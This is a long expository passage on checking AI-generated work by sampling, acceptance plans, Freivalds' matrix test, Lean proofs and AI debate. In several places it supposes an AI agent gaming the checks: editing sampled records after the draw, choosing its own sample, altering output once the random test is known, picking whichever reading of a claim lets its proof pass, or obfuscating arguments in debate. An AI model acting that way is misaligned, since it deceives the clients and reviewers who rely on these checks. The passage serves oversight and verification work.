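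### When outputs fail together

A recent audit of AI-written mathematics problems shows how much the bound depends on what counts as one check. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn competition problems into small programs. Each program produces variants of its problem, with different numbers and wording, and computes the answers. Six auditors with doctorates in science or mathematics solved a set of 209 variants without seeing the code, compared their answers with the programs', and accepted every variant.

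If the 209 variants are independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/209), or 1.4%. But they came from only 149 programs. Sixty programs, built from two years of the AIME, an American school competition, supplied two variants each, and 89 programs from a harder collection supplied one each. When a program computes the wrong thing, both its variants will probably be wrong, so the second variant adds little evidence that the program is sound. Cheng and colleagues therefore also counted each program once, which raises the bound to 2.0%. (In the table above, 149 is also the number of checks needed for 95% detection at 2%, which is the same calculation in the other direction.)

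They conclude that people can use new variants from these programs without review. For a test that draws evenly on all 149 programs, this seems reasonable if the user can accept up to 2% wrong answers, or 20 in a test of 1,000 questions. Skipping review is much less safe for someone who wants 1,000 variants of one problem, because the 2.0% is a bound on the average across programs and the audit hardly tested any single program. A program that was wrong for half of its inputs would pass two checks a quarter of the time.

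The result also does not extend to other work from the same system. Cheng and colleagues had the model write harder versions of the problems as well, which changed the calculation, so there was no known answer to compare with. Auditors at first accepted only 1,733 of these 2,299 problems, about 75%. They rejected some because the code mishandled boundary cases and others because the question could be read in two ways. A client who had checked only the easier problems and assumed the harder ones were as good would have greatly overestimated their quality.

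In the invoice example, bunched errors are harder to find only if the reviewer's checks are bunched too. Suppose the 1,000 records come from 50 suppliers with 20 invoices each, and the 20 wrong records are all from one supplier. If the reviewer draws 50 records at random from the whole batch, her chance of finding an error is still 64.5%, the same as if the errors were scattered. If she saves time by checking all the invoices from two suppliers and half of those from a third, her chance falls to 6%. If she checks one invoice from each supplier, she is certain to find an error. Under IAASA's text, auditors can't ordinarily sample a block of neighbouring items, because items in a sequence tend to resemble each other and differ from those elsewhere.

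Most cases lie between complete independence and complete dependence. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent checks a grouped sample is equivalent to by dividing n by 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the number of outputs checked in each group and r is the correlation between errors in the same group. If r is 0.2, fifty checks made up of ten records from each of five suppliers are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. If those checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 15% instead of 5.8%. This is only a rough guide, and clients seldom know r for AI work. When they don't, they can calculate the bound twice, as Cheng and colleagues did, once counting outputs and once counting groups.

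### How auditors choose a sample size

Financial auditors often sample to check whether a company's staff follow its controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. They call a breach a deviation, and before sampling they set a *tolerable rate*, the highest deviation rate at which they would still rely on the control. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control and has only the sample as evidence might set the rate at 5% or less. An auditor who plans to rely on the control less, or has other evidence, might set the rate at 10% or more.

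PCAOB's illustration matches the table above, which gives 59 checks for a tolerable rate of 5%. At that rate, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of being wrong is acceptably low, and one who finds two or more may conclude that it is too high. The illustration leaves out the case of one deviation, but the risk there also looks too high. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 has one deviation or none about 19% of the time, well above the risk of 5% to 10% that PCAOB gives as an example.

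Copying the 5% and 10% into a contract for AI work would be a mistake. They are rates of deviation from procedure, and a payment that lacks a signature is often still proper. The PCAOB therefore expects wrong amounts to be less common than deviations. If a wrong record means a wrong payment, the client will usually want a much lower tolerable rate.

Auditors also estimate the *expected rate*, the error rate they think they will find. The higher it is, the larger the sample they need. If the client can tolerate an error rate of up to 3%, a sample of 99 with no errors is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is lower. But if the true rate is 1%, which the client would be happy with, a sample of 99 will have no errors only 37% of the time, so the client would reject most of its good batches. To pass a batch at 1% and reject one at 3%, each with 95% probability, takes about 520 checks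 in a large batch, with up to nine errors allowed. Clients who want to distinguish between rates this close may find full review a better use of their time.

The expected error rate can come from earlier work or a small pilot. IAASA's text mentions both and adds that auditors normally don't run the test if they expect an unacceptably high rate. If the first 20 records contain four errors, the reviewer should send the batch back instead of spending another day measuring the error rate.

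Audit samples can be small because auditors have other evidence. In a simple model in the PCAOB's standard, the risk that a serious misstatement survives the whole audit equals the risk that it arises, times the risk that the company's own controls miss it, times the risk that the auditor's other tests miss it, times the risk that the sample misses it. If the overall risk must stay at 5%, and a misstatement is assumed certain to arise, while controls miss half of such misstatements and other tests miss 30%, the auditor can accept a risk of 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or a third, that the sample misses it.

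The client with the invoices could reason in the same way. Suppose automatic validation rules would stop half of all bad batches, and comparing totals with the bank statement would expose 70% of the rest. To catch an error rate of 2%, the reviewer would then need 55 checks instead of 149, close to the 50 she has time for. This is the best argument for small samples of AI work, but it assumes that the percentages are accurate and that the safeguards fail independently. The percentages are judgments, and a client in a hurry can easily set them too high. If the validation is done by a second AI model that makes many of the same errors as the first, the safeguards are not independent, and the reviewer will need more checks than the formula suggests.

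The PCAOB cautions auditors that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests. Clients should be just as careful about borrowing risk levels from auditors. A client whose only safeguard is the sample needs the full 149 checks given by the formula.

In August 2026, the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international auditing standards, proposed revisions to its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, partly in response to new technology. The sampling standard is not among the three.

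### Accepting a batch with a few errors

To reject fewer good batches, manufacturers allow some errors in the sample. Under an acceptance plan, the buyer checks n items and accepts the batch if at most c are wrong. The plan's operating characteristic curve shows the chance of acceptance at each error rate. The right-hand column below gives the curve for 50 checks in a batch of 1,000 with one error allowed, and the middle column gives the clean-sample rule for comparison.

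| Wrong records in 1,000 | Accepted if none of 50 is wrong | Accepted if at most one of 50 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (0.5%) | 77% | 98% |
| 10 (1%) | 60% | 91% |
| 20 (2%) | 35% | 74% |
| 30 (3%) | 21% | 55% |
| 50 (5%) | 7% | 27% |
| 80 (8%) | 1% | 8% |
| 100 (10%) | 0.4% | 3% |

The *maker's risk*, or producer's risk, is the chance that the buyer rejects a good batch. The *buyer's risk*, or consumer's risk, is the chance that the buyer accepts a bad one. Both depend on which error rates the parties count as good and bad. If an error rate of 0.5% is good and 5% is bad, the clean-sample rule has a maker's risk of 23% and a buyer's risk of 7%. Allowing one error changes these to 2% and 27%. With 50 checks and a single sample, the client can lower one risk only by raising the other. When the maker is an AI agent, the client often bears both risks, since the client pays for the agent to redo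 a good batch or for someone to review it in full.

A second sample helps, and it is most useful for doubtful batches. Suppose the reviewer accepts the batch if the first 50 records are clean and rejects it if two or more are wrong. If exactly one is wrong, she checks another 50 and accepts the batch only if all of those are sound. The maker's risk is now 6% and the buyer's risk is 9%, and she checks at most about 70 records on average.

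The parties usually fix the two risks first and then look for a plan. In an example from Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, documentation for a statistics program, a batch with 1.5% defective items should pass 95% of the time and a batch with 10% should pass 10% of the time. The smallest single-sample plan that does this checks 52 items and allows up to two defective ones. Under this plan, an in-between batch with 5% defective items, more than three times the acceptable rate, would pass about half the time.

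The main international standard for such plans allows this weakness because it is meant for a long series of batches. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (third edition, January 2026) covers administrative procedures and maintenance records as well as manufactured parts, so it could apply to invoice records. Its plans are indexed by an *acceptance quality limit*, the worst average error rate that the buyer will tolerate over time. According to ISO, the threat of rejected batches is meant to make the maker keep its average within this limit, and the plans also cap the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional poor batch. An accepted batch can therefore be worse than the limit, so a client judging a single batch should use the curve instead of the acceptance quality limit.

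*Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes*, a textbook chapter, describes two kinds of plan designed by Dodge and Romig, who popularised acceptance sampling. A lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) plan limits the buyer's chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is at a stated bad level. An average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) plan assumes that someone checks every item in a rejected batch and repairs the faults, and it limits the average error rate that remains.

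If the client checks 50 outputs from each batch of 1,000, accepts the batch when those 50 contain no errors, and otherwise reviews and corrects the whole batch, the average number of errors left per batch is at most about seven, however good or bad the agent is. A bad agent fails the sample so often that people end up correcting nearly everything.

At an error rate of 2%, though, almost two-thirds of batches fail, and the reviewers check an average of 663 records per batch instead of 50. The outcome is also more uneven than the average suggests, because about a third of the batches go through with all 20 errors and the rest end up with none.

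## When one or two errors can spoil the whole

Sampling works well against common errors and badly against rare ones. Suppose the agent improves and gets only one of the 1,000 records wrong, the payment to the wrong account. If a perfect reviewer checks 50 records at random, the per-error and batch detection probabilities are both 5%, the sampling fraction. No sampling plan with 50 checks can improve on this if each check covers one record and the reviewer has no clue where the error is. If two records are wrong, she has just under a 10% chance of finding at least one of them with 50 checks, and she needs 777 checks for a 95% chance.

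As AI work gets better, a sample of fixed size becomes less likely to contain an error. This is harmless if the remaining errors are small, because there is also less damage to prevent, but it is a serious problem if one error can do as much damage as twenty.

### Losses that add up, and losses that don't

*Additive losses* grow in proportion to the number of errors. If 20 street names in a batch of 1,000 records are misspelt and each costs the client $10 in returned post, the total loss is $200, and checking one record at random saves 20 cents on average. The client can tolerate missing most of these errors. If a check costs less than 20 cents, it is worth checking every record. If it costs more, it is not worth checking any, at least for the purpose of fixing errors. By the same arithmetic, each check is worth $50 on average when one record in the batch sends $50,000 to the wrong account.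 That is a good reason to check every payment rather than stop after 50.

In a *ruinous loss*, a single error destroys the value of the whole product. A proof with a false step doesn't prove its theorem, and an intruder needs only one hole to break into a program. Finding 19 of 20 such errors may leave the client no better off than finding none. A reviewer who reads 900 of the 1,000 records will find 90% of the errors on average, but her chance of finding all 20 is 12%. In practice she would come across the first one early and could then insist on a full review. The danger is greater when a product has just one or two ruinous errors, because a small sample will probably miss them.

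On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of one wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn research, the mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. A mathematician who had read 50 of the 722, chosen at random, would have had a 7% chance of reading the first of these. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts instead of withdrawing them, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

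### What a pass is worth

A client with a clean sample wants to know how likely the whole product is to be sound. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Feliks Bańka and Jarosław Chudziak call this probability the *predictive value of a pass*. In their model, a checker examines b of a document's n claims, chosen at random. The document is either reliable, with no false or unsupported claims, or unreliable, with f of them. It passes if the checker finds none, and the checker never misjudges a claim.

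A reliable document always passes. An unreliable one passes with probability q = C(n − f, b)/C(n, b), which is one minus the batch detection probability. If p is the probability, before the check, that the document is reliable, then Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose the client thinks the batch of 1,000 records is equally likely to be perfect or to contain exactly one error. Checking 50 records and finding no errors raises the probability that the batch is perfect from 50% to 51%. If the alternative were 20 errors instead of one, the same result would raise it to 74%.

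Bańka and Chudziak prove that a pass is weaker evidence of reliability in a longer document, if the number of errors and the number of checks stay the same. After j sound draws, the chance that the next claim is sound is 1 − f/(n − j). This chance rises with n at every draw, because the same few errors make up a smaller share of a longer document. The product of these chances is q, so q rises too, and the predictive value falls. If a document is so short that it has fewer than b sound claims, the checker will draw at least one error, so a pass proves that the document is reliable.

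To test the model, they assembled artificial documents from FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims labeled by whether text and tables support them. For each setting they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents and simulated checking each one 20 times. With two false claims and five checks, the rate at which unreliable documents passed rose from 0.220 for documents with 10 claims to 0.880 for those with 80. The predictive value fell from 0.820 to 0.532, barely above the 0.5 they had assumed before any check. Overall, 94% of the long documents passed, against 61% of the short ones, so a manager who watched only the pass rate would have thought quality was improving. FEVER, a similar dataset without tables, gave almost the same numbers. Extra checks helped somewhat. When unreliable documents had five false claims among 80, going from three checks to ten raised the predictive value from 0.550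 to 0.667.

The experiment was almost certain to agree with the model because it used the dataset's labels as a perfect checker. The formula gives 0.222 and 0.878, and the simulation gave 0.220 and 0.880. This confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence of how people check real AI-written documents.

A more important question is whether the number of errors stays fixed as a document grows. The number stays fixed if someone pads the document with true statements. When Bańka and Chudziak instead made 20% of the claims false at every length, the predictive value fell only from 0.819 to 0.761. An agent with a steady error rate is closer to the case where errors grow with length, but then a long document is also less likely to be free of errors. If each claim is independently wrong 1% of the time, a document of 10 claims is entirely right 90% of the time and one of 80 claims only 45% of the time.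 Checking five claims and finding them all correct raises these figures to 95% and 47%, but only because those five are now known to be right. The client learns nothing about the rest.

The model also gives the number of checks a client needs. Suppose the work is equally likely beforehand to contain two false claims or none. A predictive value of 0.8 then takes 5 checks for 10 claims and 40 for 80, while a value of 0.9 takes 7 checks for 10 claims and 53 for 80. For 1,000 records, the two values take 500 and 667 checks. At every length, the client has to check about half of the work for the lower value and two-thirds for the higher one.

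The predictive value a client needs depends on the stakes. If the client gains V by accepting a reliable product and loses L by accepting an unreliable one, they should accept only when the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). With $1,000 to gain and $9,000 to lose, the threshold is 0.9. Bańka and Chudziak suggest either scaling the checks with the number of claims or limiting the length of the output. Shorter output helps only if the client can do without what is left out, since splitting 1,000 records into ten batches doesn't make a single error easier to find.

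They acknowledge that real claims differ in importance, that errors can be correlated and that checkers make mistakes. Their model also counts a document with one false claim as unreliable, which suits a proof or a payment file much better than a travel guide.

### A check that touches every entry

A rare error usually escapes a sample because each check examines one piece of the work. Some tasks allow a check that depends on all the pieces. A bookkeeper can add up the 1,000 payments and compare the total with the total of the invoices. One wrong amount will make the totals differ, wherever it is. But the totals will still match if two errors cancel or a correct amount goes to the wrong account. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook calls such tests consistency checks and describes them as necessary but not sufficient.

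In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a random test that errors can't reliably evade by cancelling each other out. It checks the product AB of two matrices, A and B, which are grids of numbers. Each entry of AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding up the results. If both grids are 1,000 by 1,000, the product has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, so the usual method takes a billion multiplications.

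Suppose an AI agent returns a grid C and claims that it equals AB. The checker draws a random column t of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by t and then A by the result to get A(Bt), and multiplies C by t to get Ct. If C is right, A(Bt) and Ct always agree. Each of the three multiplications takes only about a million steps, because multiplying a grid by a column is much less work than multiplying two grids.

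Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If t is (0, 1), then A(Bt) is (22, 50) and Ct is (22, 51), so the checker sees an error in the second row. If t is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. Of the four possible draws of t, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose it.

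A wrong product passes at most half the time, wherever its errors lie and however many it has. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to a product supplied by a language model, gives the reason. Let D be AB − C, and suppose that its entry in row j and column k isn't zero. Fix every number in t except the kth. Changing the kth number from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dt by the amount of that error, so the entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Both choices are equally likely, so the chance of passing is at most one half.

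Twenty independent rounds reduce that chance to less than one in a million and take about 60 million steps. In the same number of steps, the checker could recompute 60,000 of the million entries, and she would find a single wrong entry 6% of the time.

She can do even better by drawing t from a larger set of numbers. If she uses exact arithmetic in a finite number system F, a single round passes a wrong product with probability at most 1/|F|, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on delegating language models' computations to other machines. With a billion numbers in the system, one round is enough for almost any purpose.

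*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that the checker needs access to the original grids, which a company with a secret model may not want to show, and that the error bound applies only if the maker fixed the product in advance. A maker who sees t first can alter C to pass the test. If the task is only to multiply a grid by a column, the check takes as much work as the task. Computers also usually round their results, so a checker without exact arithmetic has to allow small differences, which can mask small errors.

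Above all, the task needs an equation that any wrong answer is likely to violate. Cook lists other problems, including optimisation, solving equations and finding prime numbers, that have *certificates*, meaning evidence that takes far less effort to check than the solution took to find. But no equation connects a supplier's name to a scanned invoice. Even for matrices, the test checks only that C is the product of A and B, so it would not reveal that the client had given the agent the wrong A.

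### Proofs that a computer checks

Proof assistants provide a similarly broad check on mathematical arguments. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write theorems and their proofs. A small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true then doesn't have to read the proof, which may run to hundreds of pages. She still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's keyword for a gap. Lean will reject bad proofs no matter how many an AI writes. Cook notes that a bad proof would have to exploit an unknown bug in the proof assistant for a false result to get through.

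Translating a proof into Lean can expose errors that reviewers miss. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). On the second day, this revealed gaps in two arguments where several independent AI reviews had found nothing wrong. The model then repaired the gaps. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a similar error in a published proof. A typo had turned a condition into k ≥ md, but a later step needed k ≥ 400md. The theorem still holds with the stricter condition.

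Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had this protection, in the form of a Lean proof. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of those without a Lean proof could have flaws. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be right or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious.

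The 42% is an average and may not hold for any particular field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If Lean proofs were spread evenly through the release, he would have found about a dozen. The proofs were probably concentrated in other fields, or in a few main results with many companion papers.

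Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. Who found it affects how far to trust the remaining manuscripts. If OpenAI's audit caught the error, the others have presumably been through the same audit. If outsiders caught it, errors in less popular papers may go unnoticed until someone wants to use the result.

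### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the claim a person had in mind, and an AI often writes the formal statement. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) give a small example in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*. They had an AI check the claim that the maximum of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Lean accepted a proof of each verdict. Only the person who made the claim can choose between the two readings. An AI that has to produce a successful proof could quietly choose whichever reading lets it succeed, so they recommend that the AI settle such questions by fixed rules before running any tool, or test both readings.

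A slip in notation can also change the statement. *Maestro* (2026) describes an AI system for formal proofs that showed 22 problems in public test sets to be false as written in Lean, mostly because of translation errors. One problem asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational for a given function f. The translator had typed "f 1/2", which in Lean means f(1)/2. The infinite sum that defines f(1) has no finite value, and Lean assigns 0 to such sums. That makes f(1)/2 equal to 0, which is rational, so the statement is false. These errors were found because they made the statements false. If a mistranslation made a statement easier but left it true, the statement would get a valid proof and nobody would have a reason to look at it again.

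The gap can be wider outside mathematics. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software. Its guarantee applied to objects that fly at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do.

A Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the written proof published with it is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that OpenAI's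 paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Such mismatches are to be expected when an AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, because a repaired or replaced argument counts as success too. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a faulty proof of a simple inequality. The proof confused the single and double roots of a polynomial, and the model returned a valid proof with the correct roots. That is enough for a client who only wants to know whether the inequality holds, but a client who wants to reuse the written argument would have a wrong proof that appears to have been verified.

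They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so most translations could still be faithful, but it means someone who knows the intended theorem has to read the formal statement. That usually takes much less work than reading the proof, though the definitions behind the statement can be long.

### Checking only the disputed step

A human may have to judge whether a record matches a scanned invoice, because that isn't a mathematical statement. *Debate* is a proposed way to check a large piece of work with only a few human judgments. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and the judge examines only the point they disagree on.

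Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras worked out a version with mathematical guarantees in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In its simplest form, one system writes out every step of its work. A rival looks for an error and names one step, and the judge checks only that step. Any step the rival names will pass the check if the work is right, but a wrong conclusion must involve at least one wrong step, which a competent rival can point to. The number of human judgments doesn't have to grow with the length of the work. The honest side also needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more.

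In the invoice example, a second agent could compare every record with its source and dispute any that look wrong. If it disputes the wrong payment 90% of the time, and the reviewer rules correctly, her chance of stopping that payment rises from 5% to 90%. But if it also disputes 5% of the correct records, it will send her about 50 false alarms, which alone will take up all the time she has.

The guarantee depends on a rival agent that can find the error and will report it. If both agents make the same mistake, the reviewer has no dispute to settle. To catch such mistakes, she would have to sample some of the undisputed records as well, and her chance of catching any one error there is only the fraction of those records she samples.

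Debate can also fail when both sides are capable. A dishonest system can split a false claim into many plausible sub-claims so that finding a false one takes more computing power than anyone has. The honest rival may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to identify a false sub-claim. The same three researchers address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their protocol, one system, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, and the two repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach a question simple enough for a human to judge.

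Under this protocol, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the conclusion is stable. Roughly, this means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the conclusion much. Long proofs seem unlikely to meet this condition. If a proof depends on all of its 1,000 independent steps, lowering the probability that each step is right from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability that the whole proof is right to 37%.

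## Which outputs to check

When the records can't be checked with an equation or by a rival agent, the reviewer has to pick 50 of the 1,000 to check. How she picks them affects what she finds and what she can conclude about the other 950.

### Fixing the batch before the draw

The client should save a final copy of all 1,000 records before anyone draws the sample. If the agent can still edit the file afterwards, it could correct the 50 chosen records and leave the other 950 alone. The draw should come from a random number generator that the agent can't see or control, because asking the agent for "50 random records to check" lets it choose which of its own records get reviewed. Keeping the generator's seed, the starting number that determines its sequence, also helps because anyone can then repeat the draw and confirm that the reviewer didn't swap a hard record for an easy one.

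A corrected batch needs a new sample. Suppose the reviewer finds some swapped dates and the agent then repairs that fault throughout the file. Her 50 records have now influenced the work they were meant to test, so they are no longer a fair sample of it. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) makes this a condition of all its guarantees for software that filters documents. Results used to improve a filter can't also be used to certify it, so certifying it again requires fresh checks or a method designed in advance for repeated checking.

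### Sampling by group

Uniform sampling gives every record the same 5% chance of selection, which is a sensible default when the client has no idea where the errors are. *Stratified sampling* divides the batch into groups and draws from each separately. It is useful when some groups are likely to be worse than others.

Suppose 100 of the invoices are handwritten and 900 are printed, with ten errors in each group. A uniform sample of 50 contains, on average, five handwritten invoices and one error. If the reviewer checks 25 from each group instead, she finds 2.8 errors on average, and her chance of finding at least one rises from 64.5% to 96%.

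She has to *reweight* the errors she finds, because dividing them by 50 would put the error rate at about 5.6% when it is really 2%. Each handwritten invoice had a one in four chance of selection, so an error in one counts as four, while an error in a printed invoice counts as 36 because its chance was one in 36. On average this gives 10 + 10 = 20 errors, which is the true total.

The extra errors don't make the estimate more precise. Its standard error, a measure of how far it typically falls from the truth, is about 1.9 percentage points under either plan. The extra checks on handwritten invoices meant fewer checks on the printed ones, which make up most of the batch.

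A clean result is also less reassuring than one from a uniform sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a simple bound for stratified samples. It limits each group's error rate separately at a stricter confidence level, then averages the limits, weighted by group size. With 25 clean checks in each group, the 95% bound for the batch is 13.7%, against 5.8% for 50 clean uniform checks. Their bound is conservative, but under any method, 25 clean checks on printed invoices could not rule out an 11% error rate among those invoices. A client who mainly wants to find errors should probably accept this, while one who wants to certify the batch should keep the sample closer to uniform.

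### Sampling by value

When checking payments, auditors often use *monetary-unit sampling*, in which a payment's chance of selection is proportional to its value. In effect, they sample dollars and check the payment each one belongs to.

Suppose the 1,000 payments total $1,000,000. To make 50 selections, the reviewer picks one dollar in every $20,000. She lists the payments with a running total and draws a random starting point between 1 and 20,000, say 7,300. She checks the payments that contain the 7,300th dollar, the 27,300th, the 47,300th and so on. A $1,000 payment has a 5% chance of selection, the same as under uniform sampling. A $200 payment has a 1% chance, and any payment of $20,000 or more is certain to be selected. A $50,000 payment contains two or three of the selected dollars, so the reviewer may check slightly fewer than 50 payments.

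Each selected dollar represents $20,000. If a $500 payment should have been $400, it is overstated by 20%, so the reviewer projects an overstatement of 20% of $20,000, or $4,000. If she finds nothing wrong, the 95% limit on total overstatement is about 3 × $20,000, or $60,000, by the rule of three.

Monetary-unit sampling also makes it much harder to hide one large error. Under uniform sampling, a single bogus payment of $10,000 has a 95% chance of being missed, while ten bogus payments of $1,000 have about a 60% chance of all being missed. Under monetary-unit sampling, the chance for the single payment falls to 50% and the chance for the ten stays at about 60%, so a dishonest maker gains little by concentrating the fraud in one payment.

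Sampling in proportion to recorded value is weak at catching understated amounts. If the agent enters a $9,000 invoice as $90, the record's chance of selection falls from 45% to 0.45%, and a payment recorded as zero cannot be selected at all. A client who worries about underpaying suppliers should draw the sample from the invoices or from the suppliers' own statements.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) extends this kind of sampling to audits in which an AI system predicts how wrong each transaction is. If the predictions are accurate enough, the auditor can use them to choose which transactions to check. If they are unrelated to the real errors, the method learns to ignore them.

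### Risk scores and reweighting

The client can also give each record its own risk score and its own chance of selection, instead of sorting records into two groups. The estimated total number of errors is still correct on average, because an error in a record with selection probability π appears in the sample a fraction π of the time and counts as 1/π errors when it does. The risk scores don't have to be accurate, but the client has to know each record's selection probability.

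*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Every day the system estimates what fraction of views went to content that broke a given policy. It weights each item by its number of views multiplied by a risk score from existing safety models, using a tiny constant in place of scores near zero. It then draws items with probabilities proportional to these weights, and a language model judges whether each one breaks the policy. To calculate the estimate, the system divides each result by the item's selection probability. The risk score affects which items are drawn but is not used as evidence that an item breaks the policy.

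Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, the share of violations in the samples was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share in samples weighted by views alone, for the same number of labels. Outsiders can't check these results because Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues also published a simulation with 300,000 invented items, of which 0.5% were violations. With 10,000 draws, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Sampling by views alone would have needed roughly 3.4 times as many labels for the same precision.

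Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues squared the score, the interval narrowed by about another 15%, but when they raised it to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. At the fourth power, the system rarely drew violations with low scores, and each one it did draw counted for so much that it could greatly change the estimate. They recommend relying on the score only as much as needed to find enough violations.

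When the simulated score became worse at separating violations from other content, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but its interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe deterioration. So a poor score mostly makes the estimate less precise and doesn't bias it. But reweighting corrects only for how the system chose the items, not for wrong labels.

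### The likeliest error may not be the best one to check

A reviewer who only wants to repair errors may prefer to rank the records and check the top 50. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that ranking records only by the chance that each is wrong can waste effort. Their score multiplies that chance by how easily a reviewer could correct the error and how serious it would be, then divides by the cost of the review. If a record has a 90% chance of being wrong but the scan is too illegible to correct it from, the reviewer's time may be better spent on a record with a 50% chance whose correct total is clearly printed on the invoice.

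Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had deliberately made half of the answers wrong. They used each ranking to choose 144 answers (20%) for review. Almost all of the chosen answers were wrong, about 142 with ranking by risk and 144 with ranking by review value. But the benchmark's rules counted only about 43 of the errors chosen by risk as repairable, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value.

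The benchmark's design partly accounts for this big difference. Park and colleagues set the ratings for ease of repair and seriousness by hand for each type of error, and the type also largely determined whether an answer counted as repairable. When they raised both components of the ease rating by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. No human reviewers took part, so the test doesn't measure whether people would repair more errors.

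Ranking by review value also raised the share of wrong answers that escaped review, weighted by seriousness, from 55% to 67%, because the worst errors tended to be hard to correct. The test counts only repairs, but finding an error can be valuable even if the reviewer can't correct it. For example, a client who finds a suspicious payment can hold it until someone calls the supplier. The general point still seems right, but "ease of repair" should include anything useful the client can do about an error.

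### A minimum chance for every record

Park and colleagues report that the ranking by review value left unreviewed all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim. Any strict ranking has this problem, because outputs below the cut-off are never checked. The client should therefore keep a *random floor*, which gives every output a minimum chance of being checked, whatever its score.

Reweighting divides by the selection probability, so every output needs a nonzero chance of being checked. Otherwise, the estimate omits errors in outputs that can never enter the sample. Pinterest's system therefore includes a small constant in its weights and gives new content without a score a typical one, such as the day's median, instead of leaving it out.

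A risk score can't reveal kinds of error it wasn't designed to detect. People usually build scores from past errors or from signs of doubt, such as a blurred scan. If an agent starts swapping day and month on one supplier's clean, printed invoices, those records may all get low risk scores. The agent's own reports of doubt have the same limitation, and checking only the outputs it flags may reward it for flagging fewer.

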